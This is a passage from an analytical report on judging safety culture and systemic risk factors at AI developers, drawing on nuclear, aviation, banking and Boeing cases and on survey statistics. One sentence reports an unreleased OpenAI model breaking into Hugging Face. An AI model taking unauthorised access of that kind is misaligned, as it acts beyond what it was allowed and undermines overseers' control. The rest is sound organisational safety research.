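Regulators struggle to keep detailed rules up to date when technology changes quickly. Rasmussen reports that US regulators typically took six to ten years to develop such rules, so they came to rely more on a general duty to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards. A general duty goes out of date less easily, but it leaves the details to companies and may be hard to enforce. An assessor should therefore ask which rules apply and who checks the company's interpretation of them.

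Leadership is easier to judge from decisions than from statements. Kroll and colleagues point to site reliability engineering, the practice that large technology companies use to keep their online services running. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will accept, and delay new features when a service exceeds that limit. They can usually override the rule, but must then write a review of what happened. An AI developer could keep the same kind of record for safety limits, and an assessor could count the overrides. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. A company loses money when its service stops, whereas the harm from an unsafe model may fall on other people.

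Safety staff also need more than a formal role. In experiments on group decisions, people assigned to argue the opposing case had little effect when the rest of the group saw their dissent as a procedural exercise. Kroll and colleagues conclude that a critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions. Without these, the critic may only make it look as though someone is checking.

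The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank shows how an organisation can lose a warning by changing the model that produced it. After a test showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bond portfolio, its risk department changed core assumptions in the model behind the test. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. At an AI developer, an assessor could look for evaluations that staff redesigned soon after a bad result. Some of these changes will be genuine corrections, so the assessor would also need to see the reasons staff recorded at the time.

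Rasmussen and Svedung suggest checking whether people at any level know the safety objectives, can see how close they are to the limits, have the necessary competence, think about risk during everyday work, and give safety enough resources. These questions help an assessor find out why a factor has its effect. For example, a manager who cuts testing needs better information if the reason was that no one reported the delays, but different incentives if the manager already knew about them.

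### Three lists compared

Hendrycks and Mazeika's list is the easiest to check because it includes a safety team's headcount, computing power and budget for collecting data. It also covers the cost of safety features, the quality of leaders' judgement, the rewards in the research field, monitoring tools, maintenance, competition, social pressure and regulation. Hendrycks's textbook reduces the list to six factors: regulation, social pressure, competition, the cost of safety measures, safety culture, and "technosolutionism", which means trying to fix problems simply by adding technology.

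Kroll and colleagues instead list six patterns of failure: organisations underestimate risk, reward growth over safety, work in a permanent rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and push responsibility onto operators or users. The list does not include regulation, although they argue elsewhere that outside pressure is necessary where safety conflicts with a company's interests.

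All three lists include commercial pressure and reliance on technical fixes or on the safety of single components. Kroll and colleagues' most useful addition is the shifting of responsibility, which the other two lists omit. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although people who only supervise a machine tend to lose concentration. A hospital creates a similar problem if it asks a nurse to catch a medical chatbot's mistakes. An assessor can measure how much time and information such a reviewer has for each decision.

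Some entries on these lists fail the four-part test. For example, "safe components do not imply a safe system" is an engineering principle, not an organisational condition. The matching systemic factor is a company's practice of treating benchmark scores as proof of safety. Safety culture raises a different problem because it overlaps with several other entries, such as the suppression of bad news. An assessor who scores them separately may count the same condition twice.

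### Is AI itself a source of catastrophe?

The three works draw on much of the same safety research but disagree about which losses matter. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about hypothetical future inventions and about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself. They argue that such questions distract from how risk arises in real systems, where software, people and incentives interact. They also object that researchers concerned with existential risk have settled on a narrow set of technical solutions and treat AI as so new that older safety methods do not apply. In their view, AI safety should focus on harms that are already happening, which fall most heavily on marginalised groups.

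Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that society can learn and recover from most accidents, but an existential catastrophe would be permanent, so people cannot wait for one to happen before learning what to fix. Hendrycks adds that a catastrophe may develop through ordinary organisational failures. One scenario involves a series of steps that would not be catastrophic alone: competition leads a company to spend less on information security, someone steals a powerful model, and a malicious user then uses it to release a deadly pathogen.

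The complaint about narrow technical solutions applies to some AI research but not to Hendrycks, who also makes it and recommends broad measures. Safety research also allows assessors to judge a risk without waiting for past examples. Rasmussen and Svedung wrote that engineers cannot base a design on past accidents when the accidents are rare and large-scale, and must predict the risk from models, particularly where technology changes fast. The break-in at Hugging Face by one of OpenAI's unreleased models is also hard to explain without treating the model's own behaviour as a hazard.

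Kroll and colleagues are right that a frightening scenario cannot replace an analysis of a real organisation. A list of systemic factors shows how a catastrophe might happen, but not how likely it is. Both sides could still support many of the same changes, such as letting safety reviewers stop a release. They would disagree more about what the reviewers should test first, because a company that looks only for present harms to users may give little attention to unreleased models.

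### Hindsight and endless lists

As with drift, hindsight can make almost any lasting condition look like a cause. Kroll and colleagues cite the 1968 loss of the submarine USS *Scorpion* as an example of the danger of rushed work, because the US Navy had cut safety-critical tasks from the submarine's overhaul. But the Navy's inquiry could not establish why the submarine sank, so nobody knows whether the missing work would have saved it.

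*Can we examine safety culture in accident investigations, or should we?* (Strauch, 2015) quotes an editorial complaint that investigators find it convenient to blame an accident on an inadequate safety culture. Strauch, who worked for the US National Transportation Safety Board, proposes that investigators identify particular company decisions and explain the logic that connects each one to the accident. This would exclude vague accusations, but it would still allow investigators to cite a decision that could plausibly have contributed and in fact made no difference.

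AcciMap does not solve this problem, because it is meant to improve systems. Rasmussen and Svedung choose the factors for a map by whether they are "sensitive to improvement", not by whether the map truthfully represents the facts. This suits a designer who wants to know what to change, but it means that a factor's place on the map is not evidence of how much it contributed to the accident.

The lists also grow long. Salmon, Hulme and colleagues (2020), in *The big picture on accident causation*, combined 23 published AcciMap analyses and found 5,587 contributory factors, or about 243 per analysis. They sorted these into 79 types and concluded that the same general types consistently play a role in major accidents in different industries. The factors may be dangerous everywhere, or they may just be common everywhere, including in organisations that had no accident. How often analysts record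 a factor cannot show which explanation is right. *Complexity theory in accident causation* (2021) also tested AcciMap on a set of incidents and questioned the method's capability.

As one way to set priorities, Hendrycks offers a list by the environmental scientist Donella Meadows of twelve places where a small change can greatly affect a system. Changes to quantities such as budgets rank low, changes to information flows and rules rank higher, and changes to the system's goals rank near the top. For the hypothetical developer with unfinished tests, hiring two more evaluators changes a quantity, letting the head of evaluation report to the board changes the information flow, and rewarding managers for safe releases instead of early ones changes the goal. But the two evaluators would have been enough, and hiring them is probably much easier than changing what a company rewards. The list helps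 identify options but does not measure how much each would reduce risk.

### Comparison with organisations that had no accident

A well-run organisation may also be short of staff and under pressure from competitors. As with Alaska's longer maintenance intervals, researchers need to know how often a factor is present without an accident. Suppose 10 of 100 companies had a serious accident, and nine of those 10 were understaffed. If 81 of the other 90 were also understaffed, the accident rate was 10% among understaffed companies (9 of 90) and 10% among the rest (1 of 10), so staffing made no difference. If only 18 of the other 90 were understaffed, the rate was 33% among understaffed companies (9 of 27) and about 1% among the rest (1 of 73). An investigator who studied only the accidents would find nine of the 10 companies understaffed in both cases.

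The invented figures show what is missing from studies that begin with disasters, including the one by Kroll and colleagues. Even a full comparison would not prove that low staffing causes accidents, since understaffed companies might also use more dangerous technology. Comparing airlines partly avoids this problem. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, noted that airlines around the world fly similar aircraft in comparable conditions and train their crews to very similar standards, yet the risk to their passengers differed in 1995. Something other than technology probably explains part of the difference, although fatal accidents are so rare that one year's figures also reflect chance.

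Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020), in *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, analysed 16 near-miss reports from France's civil aviation investigators. They recorded both protective factors and factors that contributed to the danger, and found similar numbers of each across similar levels of the system. They suggest that the way these factors influence each other may help to distinguish accidents from near misses and normal work. If so, an assessor who records only harmful conditions will miss part of what keeps an organisation safe. However, the study does not establish how often the same factors are present when nothing goes wrong, because it included no uneventful flights.

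Signs of good management can also mislead. Strauch describes a shipping company that exceeded regulatory requirements in several ways and whose safety audits found only minor problems. One of its ships then hit a highway bridge, and investigators found a gap between what employees believed about safety on board and what the crew did. Audited companies may still have fewer accidents on average, so this one case does not show that audits are useless.

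There are too few frontier AI developers to learn much from comparing whole companies, but each releases many models and updates. Researchers could record staffing, unfinished tests and overruled objections before every release, then compare the releases that led to an incident with those that did not. They would have to define an incident in advance and search equally hard for incidents after every release, because otherwise the teams that report their problems most honestly would look the most dangerous.

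This method would still miss any factor that all the releases share. If every developer is always under heavy competitive pressure, comparing their releases cannot show how much that pressure adds to the risk. Researchers would have to compare periods of stronger and weaker competition, or look at other industries where the pressure varies.

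## What safety culture means

Safety culture is harder for an assessor to record than the number of staff or unfinished tests before a release, partly because people mean different things by the term.

### From Chernobyl to a definition

The term "safety culture" comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that promotes the safe use of nuclear energy. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during an electrical test. Soviet experts presented their account in Vienna that August, and the IAEA's safety advisory group summarised it in the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). The group attributed the accident to "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules", which the reactor's design made worse. Its proposed remedies included a "nuclear safety culture",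 which plants should combine with "the necessary disciplinary measures". At first, the term referred largely to how operators behaved.

The same group's *Safety Culture* (IAEA, 1991), also known as INSAG-4, defines safety culture as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in both organisations and individuals, which ensures that safety issues at nuclear plants "receive the attention warranted by their significance" as "an overriding priority". It has two parts. Managers provide a framework, which includes enough staff to work without undue haste and rewards that do not depend on output alone. Staff respond with a questioning attitude, careful work and open communication, because following good procedures mechanically is not enough.

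The group expected every organisation to reply, "But this is what we do already", so it added a long list of questions about visible signs of safety culture, such as whether staff follow procedures even when they know a quicker method. The list was meant to help organisations examine themselves, and the group warned against using it as a yes/no checklist. Seven years later, the IAEA (1998) reported that the definition was widely known but practical guidance was still lacking.

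Under the 1991 definition, a careless plant has no safety culture, while other definitions allow it to have a bad one. *What is safety culture?*, from the British rail safety body RSSB, lists several definitions, including the Confederation of British Industry's "the way we do things around here", and notes that no definition is universal. The broader usage is more practical for an assessor because every organisation has shared assumptions and habits, good or bad, that affect safety.

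The 1991 definition also requires someone to judge how significant an issue is. The shuttle's damaged seals got plenty of attention at NASA, but the engineers misjudged how much the damage mattered.

### Climate and the layers of culture

Safety climate is what employees say about safety priorities at a given time, usually in answer to a questionnaire. Griffin and Curcuruto describe it as a set of shared perceptions, which researchers can study in a team, a company or a whole industry. Climate can change within weeks, for example after a frightening near miss, while older habits continue.

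Safety culture can also vary within one company. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, report that senior executives consistently rate their organisation's safety culture more highly than middle managers and frontline staff do. An assessor who speaks only to executives will therefore tend to get a flattering picture.

The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein explained in *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (2010) why answers to questions reveal only part of a culture. He distinguished three levels of culture by how visible they are. Artefacts are what an observer can see, such as rules, forms and behaviour. Below them are stated beliefs and values. The deepest level, which Schein regarded as the essence of culture, consists of assumptions that people take for granted and are often unaware of.

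The levels can differ, as in the release example's invented AI developer. Its summary form, which has no box for tests that nobody ran, is an artefact. The developer's stated value might be that no model goes out until the company knows it is safe, but the form suggests an assumption that a model is safe unless a test shows otherwise.

nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture* quotes Schein's advice to look for such conflicts between what people do and what they profess, then find out what drives the behaviour. This is a good way to start, but the last step is an inference. Whoever designed the form may have forgotten a box. If managers also treat missing results as good news in meetings and launch decisions, the assumption becomes a more likely explanation.

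### What happens to bad news

James Reason, who developed the Swiss cheese model, divided safety culture into five elements. He argued that serious accidents are too rare to guide an organisation, so it has to learn from errors and near misses instead. An organisation that does so has an informed culture, in which the people who run the system know its current dangers. The other four elements make this possible:

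- in a just culture, people trust that they can admit an honest mistake without punishment;
- in a reporting culture, they do admit it, and also report near misses;
- in a flexible culture, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank;
- in a learning culture, managers draw the right conclusions and change something.

Reason's account predicts that bad news will not get through if any of these elements is missing. Staff keep their mistakes to themselves when there is no just culture. If the organisation lacks a learning culture, they may file many reports that nobody analyses properly, as happened with reports from US nuclear plants before Three Mile Island.

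The American sociologist Ron Westrum classified organisations by how they handle information. Leaders in a pathological organisation care most about their own power, so people hoard information or use it as a weapon. In a bureaucratic organisation, people protect their department and its rules. In a generative one, they concentrate on the mission and get information to whoever needs it. DORA, a research programme on software teams, reproduces Westrum's table in *Generative organizational culture*. In that table, pathological organisations punish messengers and bureaucratic ones neglect them. In Geraghty's version, in *Westrum's Organisational Cultural Typologies*, generative organisations train them.

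Kelley's neglected memo at Babcock & Wilcox fits the bureaucratic type. Westrum's example of a generative response comes from a Massachusetts hospital, where a urologist noticed in 1999 that biopsies had missed patients' prostate cancer. The hospital rechecked 279 biopsies and found 20 wrong diagnoses. It then hired consultants to review about 6,000 more, informed the state authorities and wrote 88,000 letters to patients.

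If Westrum is right, a healthy organisation may appear to have more problems than an unhealthy one. Amy Edmondson, who studies teams, compared eight hospital units and found that those with more open nursing supervisors reported far more errors, with a tenfold difference between the extremes. Westrum thinks the other units were more likely to have left errors unreported than to have made so few. An assessor who rewards a company for a low number of reports may therefore be rewarding it for not reporting errors.

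The psychologist Patrick Hudson and colleagues extended Westrum's types into a five-step maturity ladder. They called the middle step "calculative", which Geraghty notes was once Westrum's name for the bureaucratic type. The table applies the ladder to a case in which an evaluator at the invented developer warns that two of the eight required tests will not be finished before launch.

| Step | What probably happens to the warning |
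|---|---|
| Pathological | The manager tells the evaluator to keep quiet and gives the next project to someone else. |
| Reactive | Nobody acts until a released model harms someone. The company then hires more evaluators. |
| Calculative | The manager logs the problem correctly, but the launch goes ahead because no rule covers unfinished tests. |
| Proactive | The company delays the launch and checks whether other launches have the same problem. |
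| Generative | The team had already raised the problem when the safety group added the tests, and the company had changed its plans. |

The ladder gives managers something to aim for, but it reduces culture to a single scale. A company might respond to security flaws like a generative organisation and to warnings about launch dates like a pathological one. Averaging these into one step would describe neither response, so it is more useful to place particular decisions on the ladder than whole companies.

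### Where just culture draws the line

An organisation with a just culture punishes recklessness but not honest mistakes. The IAEA's advisory group took this position in 1991. Its guidance treats errors mainly as a source of experience, but expects managers to discipline staff for gross negligence or repeated failings, in a way that does not encourage people to hide their mistakes. This differs from a "no blame" culture, which, taken literally, would excuse everyone.

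The difference between an error and recklessness depends on what people did and knew, not on how much harm followed. Suppose an evaluator mistypes a file name and tests the wrong model. This is an error, even if the untested model later injures someone. But it is reckless for an evaluator to copy last year's results into the new report to meet the launch date, knowing that the new model may be more dangerous, even if that model turns out to be harmless.

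Many cases lie between these two. An evaluator might skip a repeat test because everyone on the team does so and the manager has never objected. For such cases, Reason recommended a substitution test, which means considering whether a colleague with similar training would probably have done the same in that situation. If so, punishing one person will achieve little, because the next person will take the same shortcut.

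The test excuses the evaluator but leaves open who allowed the shortcut to become normal. A manager who knew of the danger and kept the launch date anyway may have been reckless. Critics of the systemic view may see the test as an excuse for anything that enough people do, but a just culture is too lenient only if investigators stop before they examine the manager's role.

Sidney Dekker is more interested in who draws the line than in where it lies. Dobbe summarises Dekker's advice that organisations should keep these judgements separate from performance reviews, explain how people reach them, allow appeals, and involve people who understand the work. Staff should also have a say in who judges. Who judges matters most in the middle cases, where a manager who set the impossible deadline has an interest in calling the shortcut reckless. It matters less for the evaluator who copied old results,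 because any fair panel would probably find that person at fault.

### Something an organisation has, or something it is?

Managers often treat culture as something that their organisation has and that they can improve. World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture* describes a model that lets organisations set goals, make changes and measure their progress. On the opposing view, an organisation is a culture. Glendon and Stanton explain in *Perspectives on Safety Culture* that all its members create the culture and no group owns it. Managers who try to manipulate it to force rapid change are likely to fail, because they misunderstand how it works.

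Kroll and colleagues draw on the sociologist Susan Silbey's warning that engineers tend to treat culture like an operating system they can install. They argue that a culture makes some actions legitimate but does not ensure that they happen. For example, it may permit a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the decision will hold only if the airline has already accepted the short-term loss. Permission to raise a concern achieves little if the organisation reopens the argument every time, so it has to agree in advance which concerns will settle the matter.

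The two views are closer than they sound. *Safety Culture* (Bisbey et al., 2019) describes culture as relatively stable but open to gradual change. In this account, certain conditions allow employees to adopt safety values, and the consequences of acting on those values then strengthen or weaken them. If this is correct, managers can change the conditions directly but cannot dictate what employees learn from them. For example, an evaluator who is passed over for promotion after delaying a launch will learn something different from what a new safety policy says.

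The dispute matters when an assessor has to decide how much credit to give a company for a new programme, such as a channel for anonymous concerns. If culture is something managers can change, the programme is evidence of improvement, but if culture is something the organisation is, the programme is so far only an artefact. The assessor can record the programme without settling the dispute, then see what happens to the first serious concerns. The best evidence is a concern that changed a decision even though it delayed the company's work or cost it money, especially if evaluators, managers and executives give the same account of the episode in separate interviews.

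### A label after the accident

"Poor safety culture" can be an empty explanation. By the 1991 definition, an organisation with a safety culture gives safety issues the attention they deserve. Saying that people ignored a danger because they had no safety culture then means only that they lacked whatever makes people pay attention to danger.

Investigators still use the phrase this way. After the fatal Uber crash in 2018, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the company had inadequate procedures for assessing risk, supervised its test drivers ineffectively and did too little about their tendency to rely on the automation. Dobbe quotes the Board's conclusion that these failings were "a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". Uber could work out what to fix from the three findings alone, so the conclusion adds something only if the Board had separate evidence that they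 shared a cause.

The Chernobyl diagnosis has a similar weakness, because it fits both the original account of the accident and a substantially revised one, and so cannot help anyone choose between them. In 1992 the IAEA's advisory group reviewed new information and withdrew several accusations against the operators. No rule had forbidden them to run the reactor for long periods at low power, and normal procedures had required them to disable one of the automatic shutdown signals. The group now gave much more weight to the reactor's design, including control rods that could briefly increase the reaction as they entered the core. It still considered some of the operators' actions badly misjudged, and it still blamed a deficient safety culture, which it now found throughout the Soviet organisations that designed, ran and regulated reactors.

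The 1992 review also contains a better use of the idea of safety culture. Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered the fault in the control rods in 1983, but nobody corrected it or followed up any warnings sent to other plants. An assessor in 1984 could have traced the response to this discovery and predicted that the same organisations would mishandle the next warning, without knowing that a reactor would explode.

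## How safety culture is measured and what it predicts

To predict how the Soviet authorities would handle their next warning, an assessor would have needed evidence collected before the accident. The nuclear industry now has detailed methods for collecting such evidence. The IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) recommends a full assessment every two to three years, by a team of eight to twelve people from all levels of the organisation, including at least one safety culture specialist.

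The team also needs a description of a good safety culture to compare its results with. In November 2004 the US nuclear industry adopted eight principles, including trust throughout the organisation, a questioning attitude and decisions that put safety first. An NRC document lists them alongside the regulator's own categories. The NRC's 2011 policy statement encourages a positive safety culture but does not require one (Lochbaum, 2014, *NRC and Safety Culture*).

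NRC inspectors record signs of a weak culture. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) gives the example of a maintenance worker who does a job without an approved work order. The inspector reports this and may attribute it to a wider problem with how the plant controls its work. If inspectors trace four or more findings to the same problem within 12 months, the NRC considers whether the plant is doing enough about it.

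### From questionnaires to overdue repairs

A questionnaire is the easiest way to reach many people. Everyone answers the same questions anonymously, and the assessor can compare departments or repeat the questionnaire later. But the IAEA warns that numbers can make the results look more precise than they are, and that the results are less valid when the response rate is below 70%.

Scores also depend on which statements a survey includes. Morrow and colleagues asked US nuclear workers to rate statements on a seven-point scale. Statements about personal responsibility, such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", averaged 6.54, while those about managers' commitment, such as whether the station routinely rewards people for reporting safety issues, averaged 5.07. Almost everyone accepts that they are personally responsible, so statements about personal responsibility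 do little to distinguish a good plant from a bad one.

Interviews can show why people answer as they do. An interviewer might ask how the plant makes decisions about operational safety, or let the interviewee choose the subjects and note which ones never come up. But interviewees are not anonymous, and they may be careful with anyone who seems to represent management. In a focus group, where several people discuss a topic, the assessor can also see who defers to whom, but a dominant member may keep the others from speaking.

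*Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2012) reports that questionnaires and interviews gave different results at Norway's rail administration in 2010, and argues that questionnaires alone are not enough. Rolfsen is a consultant and so stands to gain from longer assessments, but the IAEA also considers it essential to use several methods.

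Observers watch people at work, for example during a shift handover. This gives direct evidence of behaviour, but people act differently when someone is watching, and observers from inside the organisation may overlook habits they share. Observers may also be tempted to draw general conclusions from a few visits.

Documents such as policies, procedures and investigation reports show how the organisation intends to work. Some exist mainly to satisfy a regulator, so the assessor has to check whether staff know about them and use them.

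Operating records are harder to make look better for an assessor. They show how many procedures await revision, how many repairs are overdue and how quickly managers act on safety concerns. The number of near-miss reports is hard to interpret because it rises both when a plant becomes more dangerous and when its staff report more honestly. A growing list of overdue repairs is clearer evidence of trouble, although managers can shorten it by moving the deadlines. Following a sample of reports and repairs from start to finish helps an assessor see what changed.

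The IAEA advises the team to analyse the results of each method separately before comparing them, so that early results do not influence how it reads the others. The team should also describe what it found before judging it against a standard. Suppose most staff agree in the questionnaire that safety comes first, but interviewees say that managers praise whoever restarts the plant soonest, and safety repairs are months late. The conflict between these results is the most useful finding, and averaging them would hide it. Carroll's *Safety Culture as an Ongoing Process* describes a nuclear plant department that used a survey to start an inquiry into an apparent problem with its culture.

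### From individual answers to a group score

Culture is shared, so a group's average score describes its culture only if its members broadly agree. A team whose members all answer 3 out of 5 has the same average as a team split evenly between 1 and 5, but only the first team has a shared view.

Researchers check this with two statistics. The first, ICC(1), is the share of all the variation in individual answers that comes from differences between groups. It is close to zero if colleagues agree no more than strangers do, and 1 if all the members of each group give the same answer but the groups differ. The second, ICC(2), estimates how stable a group's average is, and researchers usually want at least 0.70. If each group has *k* respondents, the two are related as follows:

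ICC(2) = *k* × ICC(1) / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ICC(1))

Morrow and colleagues had an average of 46 respondents at each of 63 plants, and the plants' average scores passed the 0.70 test. Their published figures imply an ICC(1) of about 0.056 and an ICC(2) of about 0.73. This means only about 6% of the variation in answers was between plants, and the rest was among colleagues at the same plant. The plant averages were stable because each combined many answers. With ten respondents per plant, ICC(2) would have been only about 0.37.

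Passing the test therefore shows that the plants differ and that a similar sample would give similar averages, but not that the people at a plant see safety the same way.

### What a company average can hide

A hypothetical AI developer has 400 employees, who rate its safety culture on a scale from 1 to 5. The 40 safety staff rate it 2.3 on average, and the other 360 employees rate it 4.3. The company average is (360 × 4.3 + 40 × 2.3) / 400 = 4.1. A board that sees only this average will probably be pleased, although the people who know most about the company's safety work are dissatisfied.

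The average could hardly have revealed this. It would still have been almost 4.0 if all 40 safety staff had given the lowest possible score. If half of them had not answered and the other half had still averaged 2.3, it would have risen to 4.2, so the company can look healthier when staff who give low scores stop responding.

Reporting the most common answer instead of the average would probably not help either. Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022), in *'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, prefer the most common answer because culture depends on what most people share. But they make an exception for a minority with a lot of formal or informal power, because it can influence the culture more than the majority does. If the 40 safety staff can stop a release, their views matter far out of proportion to their number. If they cannot, their low score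 may help explain how the company overlooks problems.

The remedy is to compare the right groups. The NRC Office of the Inspector General commissioned a survey of NRC staff that included comparisons by location, office, job function and grade. The invented developer would have missed the split if it had compared only its offices in different cities and each had a similar share of safety staff. A random sample of 46 respondents would also have been too small, because it would include only four or five people from the safety group.

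The split does not show which group is right. Safety staff may see failures that others never hear about, apply stricter standards, or be in a dispute with one manager. The assessor could ask both groups about the same recent release, then check the records for objections that managers overruled.

### The expert panel on Boeing

After the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed a law in 2020 requiring an outside review of Boeing's safety management. The FAA convened an expert panel in March 2023 that included members from NASA and the FAA. The panel's report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, appeared in February 2024.

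The panel examined more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys by the company and two unions. It also held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each. The Boeing interviewees came from six sites and ranged from line workers to a board member, and the panel interviewed FAA staff as well. It judged Boeing's safety culture by Reason's five elements, which the company had adopted as its own model.

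The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees. Boeing's written procedures followed the international framework for managing safety, but many employees did not know about the company's safety culture programme or its purpose, and understanding varied from site to site. Boeing counted how many people completed its safety training but did not measure what they had learned. Product safety made up only about 4% of the annual bonus for 2022.

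The findings about reporting show why an assessor needs several methods. Boeing launched a confidential channel called Speak Up in 2019, so anyone who read only the documents would have concluded that staff had a safe way to report problems. In interviews, employees said they did not trust the channel's anonymity and preferred to tell their managers. The panel could not verify that managers systematically recorded and resolved these concerns. Boeing's rules also allowed managers who decided on pay and promotions to investigate reports from within their own reporting chain, which made some employees hesitate to report anything.

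The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone. In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations.

The FAA panel's review of Boeing had several weaknesses. Some interviewees said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. The report uses phrases such as "many Boeing employees" without giving numbers, and it does not compare Boeing with another manufacturer, so readers cannot tell how unusual the problems it describes are. Serious quality problems with Boeing's aircraft became public during the review, and the panel acknowledged that they added to its concerns, so it knew of some bad results when it judged the culture.

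These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. Employees' awareness of a programme is hard to judge without numbers or a comparison. But the conflict of interest in investigations comes from how Boeing assigned responsibilities, so anyone with access to the company's procedures can check it. Boeing could also correct it by giving the investigations to people outside the reporting chain, without first changing anyone's attitudes.

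### A favourable survey before a blowout

A harder test is to assess a culture and then see what happens. In 2003 workers on Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform, took part in a safety culture survey. The following year the platform's operator, Statoil, lost control of a well. A cloud of gas surrounded the platform but did not ignite (Wackers and Coeckelbergh, 2008). Helicopters evacuated most of the crew, while about 35 people stayed to pump drilling mud into the well and eventually regained control.

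In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen compared the survey with two investigations of the incident to test whether the survey had any predictive value. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues describe the result as an inverse relationship, meaning that the survey results were the opposite of what the investigators found.

Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues had a similar opportunity in 2013, when a taxiing Dutch air force helicopter struck a light post with its rotor blades. A few weeks earlier, 31 of the squadron's 76 members had completed a survey based on the maturity ladder. For each of 28 items, they chose one of five descriptions, one for each step from pathological to generative.

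The most common survey answers on openness were at the top two steps, but the accident investigators blamed poor communication in the cockpit. The co-pilot had seen the light post and decided not to mention it, and the pilot changed course without telling the crew. The squadron's balance between its missions and flight safety also looked better in the survey than in the investigation.

However, the survey contained a warning about learning from reports. The most common answer, chosen by 39% of respondents, was that nothing changes after a safety report. The investigators found that a similar accident had happened three years earlier. An assessor might have learned more by following up this answer than from the squadron's generally high scores.

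Such contrasts have several possible explanations. People may not notice risky habits that have become normal to them, as the theory of drift would predict. A survey also describes a whole workforce, while investigators concentrate on the few people and decisions closest to the accident and have the benefit of hindsight.

The investigation is therefore an imperfect standard for judging the survey. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015) warns that investigators in the Norwegian petroleum industry may stop looking for causes too early when they explain behaviour by "culture". It adds that blaming widespread rule-breaking on a poor culture may have led companies to concentrate on enforcing compliance. At Snorre Alpha, the people who saved the platform broke several safety rules, including when they restored the main power to pump the mud, so an assessor who counted violations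 would have scored the rescue as a failure.

Both cases show that an organisation with a good score can still have a serious accident. They do not support the stronger claim in the helicopter study's title, that such assessments "inversely predict" outcomes. That would mean organisations with better scores tend to have more accidents, and one squadron or one platform is not enough to establish a trend. Squadrons with lower scores might have had even more accidents.

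Surveys sometimes reveal problems before an accident. News in English, a Norwegian news site, reported that a survey by the country's petroleum regulator, carried out before an accident on an offshore field, had found operations starting without risk analyses in place. But the survey covered the whole industry, so it could not have been used to predict where the accident would happen.

### Do better scores go with fewer injuries?

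Researchers combine many studies in a meta-analysis to test whether safety climate scores predict injuries, because single cases cannot show this. They usually report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A negative correlation between climate scores and injuries means workplaces with better scores tend to have fewer injuries, and zero means no linear relationship.

Morrow and colleagues summarise three of these reviews. Michael Christian and colleagues (2009) found an average correlation of −0.39 between an organisation's safety climate and its safety outcomes, across six studies. Jeremy Beus and colleagues (2010) found −0.24 for injury rates, across 11 studies. Sharon Clarke (2006) separated studies by design and found that the correlation with accidents had a strength of 0.22 in 25 studies that looked at past accidents and 0.35 in six that tracked later accidents. All these figures are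 corrected for measurement error, which makes them stronger than the raw correlations.

These correlations are modest but useful. If climate scores and injury rates both follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.24 means that about 58% of the companies in the worse half for climate would also be in the worse half for injuries, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. With a correlation of −0.39, the share would be about 63%.

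The direction of the effect is less certain. Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted an organisation's climate score more strongly than the score predicted injuries. Employees who see a colleague get hurt may conclude that managers do not care about safety, so a company that has avoided injuries by luck could earn a high score. Clarke's stronger result in the forward-looking studies suggests that the link is not only a reaction to past accidents, though there were only six of them.

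Climate correlates more strongly with how safely people say they behave, at 0.43 to 0.61 across the reviews. But the same employees often report both, and those who view their workplace positively in general will tend to rate both highly, which raises the correlation. In a five-year study, Andrew Neal and Mark Griffin (2006) found that a group's climate predicted its members' motivation, which influenced their behaviour, which in turn predicted accidents the following year. Climate did not predict those accidents directly. The effect may exist but become too weak to detect after passing through several steps.

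Studies of whole organisations also tend to be small. Kathryn Mearns and colleagues (2003) compared 13 offshore installations and found that those with better scores tended to have fewer accidents, but the relationship was not statistically significant. With so few installations, they could have missed a real effect of moderate size.

In 2022, Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues still found little evidence that assessments predict accidents. They also cite a 2018 review by Anastacio Goncalves Filho and Patrick Waterson, which concluded that maturity ladders assume steady progress from one step to the next. If a culture can slip back between assessments, last year's rating does not reliably indicate this year's risk. EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, describes a contractor that ran the same survey in 2017 and 2020 and found statistically significant links between the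 results and its performance records. With only two rounds at one organisation, other changes over those three years could explain the links.

### The study of 63 nuclear plants

An early review for the NRC reported that evidence linking culture to safe operation was easier to find for chemical plants than for nuclear ones. Morrow and colleagues, two of whom worked at the NRC and one at the nuclear industry's safety institute, later added evidence on nuclear plants. In the summer of 2010, they surveyed a random sample of workers at 97% of US nuclear plant sites. Of the 6,333 people invited, 48% responded, and 2,876 gave usable answers to 60 questions.

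They then compared each plant's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011. The table shows the correlations for eight of these measures. An asterisk marks correlations that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Measure of performance | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Inspection findings about how the plant finds and fixes problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
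| Rate of events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
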